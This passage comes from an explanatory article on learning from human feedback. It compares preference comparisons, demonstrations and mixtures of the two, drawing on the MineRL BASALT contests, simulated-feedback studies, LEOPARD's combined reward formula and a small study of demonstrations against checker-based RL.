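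The two preference entries finished just below the baseline, but the contest is poor evidence that using preferences hurt their performance. Both entries also learned from demonstrations, and no two entries differed only in the kind of feedback. The gaps are tiny, and KAIROS beat the baseline on the cave and the house but lost on the other two tasks. The teams also had different skills and spent their time on different problems. KABasalt, for instance, had to do a lot of work to make RL software compatible with the supplied model.

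The rules also made imitation the practical choice. Teams had at least 60 times as many hours of demonstrations as of feedback. Retraining for all four tasks could take no more than four days on a single graphics processor. This limit was tighter for RL than for cloning, because an RL agent has to practise in the game, while cloning needs only the recordings. Even the best agent remained far behind a person.

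The winner of the previous year's contest also combined scripts, an image classifier and imitation, and scored 0.67, according to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The runner-up scored 0.61 with a form of inverse reinforcement learning that used only the demonstrations.

The third-placed team tried the Atari method of Ibarz and colleagues, but didn't have time to collect human comparisons. It used automatic rules to rank people's clips above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted more than 80% of these labels correctly, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted the version trained by imitation. A model can predict such labels by telling smooth play from clumsy play, without learning to recognise a cave.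 Human judges would have supplied the missing information, so the failure is stronger evidence against the automatic labels than against learning from comparisons.

### Equal numbers and unequal effort

Simulated feedback removes the differences between teams. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, generated six kinds of it from the true reward and from expert agents trained on that reward:

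- ratings of a clip from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations by an expert agent
- corrections, in which the expert improves on a particular clip
- descriptions, which give a reward to a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons of two such groups

The team used 10,000 items of each kind of feedback in ten environments, including simulated robots and highway driving. In many environments, other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons. The two kinds based on descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations did best with a swimming robot.

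Ten thousand demonstrations or descriptions would take a person far more effort than 10,000 comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reported about five hours for 5,000 Atari comparisons, so 10,000 would take about ten. If a person needed 30 seconds to set up and perform each demonstration, 10,000 of them would take about 83 hours. Descriptions would be even harder, because someone would have to put a number on an average of many robot positions and motor commands, which is close to writing the reward function by hand. The simulation could assign these numbers easily because it already had the true reward.

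Expert demonstrations were also free and always available, so the experiment left out tasks that nobody can demonstrate, where comparisons have their clearest advantage. When Metz and colleagues reduced the number of items, comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. They caution that their way of cutting the data may have disadvantaged ratings and descriptions.

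Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, compared mixtures directly. Their method, LEOPARD, can learn from comparisons, good demonstrations and bad ones that show what to avoid. They tested it in four simulated environments, with 16 runs for each mixture. Higher scores are better:

| Feedback | Half Cheetah (running) | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant (walking) |
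|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Good demonstrations alone did best in two environments, mixtures did best in the other two, and comparisons alone never came first. But the researchers set the amount of each kind of feedback separately, aiming for moderate performance when LEOPARD used that kind alone, so the top two rows partly reflect those choices. The mixtures are a fairer test because they used a share of each amount instead of the full amounts combined. Even there, some differences are small compared with the variation between runs, including the best mixture's 630-point lead in Half Cheetah.

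### Demonstrations against a checker

In a small study from November 2026, Sagtani and Garg compared demonstrations with RL on a verifiable reward (*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*). They gave a 3-billion-parameter language model the settings and logs of a faulty AI training job. The model had to name the fault, calculate quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A fixed program checked each part and gave partial credit.

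They trained the model on 1,200 correct answers, on the checker's rewards, or on the answers first and the rewards afterwards. They then tested it on 200 hard tasks and on 241 tasks that differed in wording and details from those in training. A perfect score is 1:

| Training | Hard tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| RL with the checker | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Demonstrations | 0.828 | 0.855 |
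| Demonstrations, then RL | 0.830 | 0.858 |

The demonstrations produced nearly all of the improvement. On the types of task chosen for the main test, RL then raised scores by 0.22 percentage points on hard tasks, which could be chance, and by 0.33 points on altered tasks, which was just outside the margin of error.

Sagtani and Garg suggest that RL gave the model little to learn from because its remaining mistakes were so consistent. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks it hadn't fully mastered, its three test answers got identical scores. With their RL method, as with DeepSeek's, a model learns nothing from a question if all its answers earn the same reward.

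The demonstrations were unusually good because the program that generated the tasks also generated perfect answers. The RL ran for only 60 steps, and the whole study cost less than $9 in computing. By comparison, DeepSeek ran 1,700 steps in the final stage of R1's training alone, and R1-Zero learned to solve competition problems without any demonstrations of reasoning. So the study shows that copying can be a cheap way to start when correct answers are already available, but it doesn't show that RL adds little in general.

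It also tested a checker, with no human judge or reward model. Comparisons might have the same difficulty, though, because choosing between two answers that contain the same mistake can't teach the model to avoid it.

### Why developers combine them

Early in training, an agent's attempts are mostly bad in the same way, so comparing them gives it little guidance. A demonstration quickly teaches it behaviour worth refining. Once the agent can do the task passably, more demonstrations mostly repeat what it has learned, but a comparison can correct a particular fault or reward an improvement that the demonstrator never made.

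Bıyık and colleagues proved that, in their setting, it is most efficient to ask for demonstrations before comparisons. The program can use what it learns from a demonstration to choose better questions, but it can't influence what the person demonstrates. It also looks for questions that are both informative and easy to answer. If a car needs to learn how fast to merge, and any speed from 20 to 30 miles an hour is possible, asking a passenger to compare 24.9 and 25.1 would split the range in half, but no passenger could tell the difference. The program stops asking when the next answer is worth less than the effort of giving it.

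OpenAI used the same order for InstructGPT. But a developer doesn't have to stop using the demonstrations when the comparisons begin. LEOPARD trains its reward model on both throughout. It treats a demonstration as a choice that beats all the agent's own attempts, with probability

P = exp(R_d) / ( exp(R_d) + Σ exp(R_a) )

where R_d is the demonstration's total reward, R_a is the total for one of the agent's attempts, and the sum runs over all of them. With a single attempt, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

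In all four environments, this worked much better than a two-stage method, inverse reinforcement learning followed by training on comparisons. In Half Cheetah, it scored 5,650, while the two-stage method scored at most 1,540. But the two-stage method may have been a weak baseline. Its best score in Ant was −766, while the same kind of inverse reinforcement learning scored 1,780 from demonstrations alone, though with twice as many demonstrations.

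LEOPARD's formula also assumes that the demonstrations are better than anything the agent does, which stops being true if the agent outperforms the demonstrator. Ibarz and colleagues found a similar problem in Enduro, where the tester was a mediocre driver and the combined agent did worse than the one that learned only from comparisons. Gradually removing the training pressure to copy the tester's actions helped in Enduro, but it made the agent worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it still needed the tester's guidance.

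Adding more kinds of feedback doesn't reliably help either. When Metz and colleagues averaged the reward models from all six kinds, the result matched the best single kind for one running robot, but for a walking robot it was no better than the average performance of the six kinds used separately. In LEOPARD's tests, adding bad demonstrations to good ones helped in Cliff Walking but lowered the score in the other three environments.
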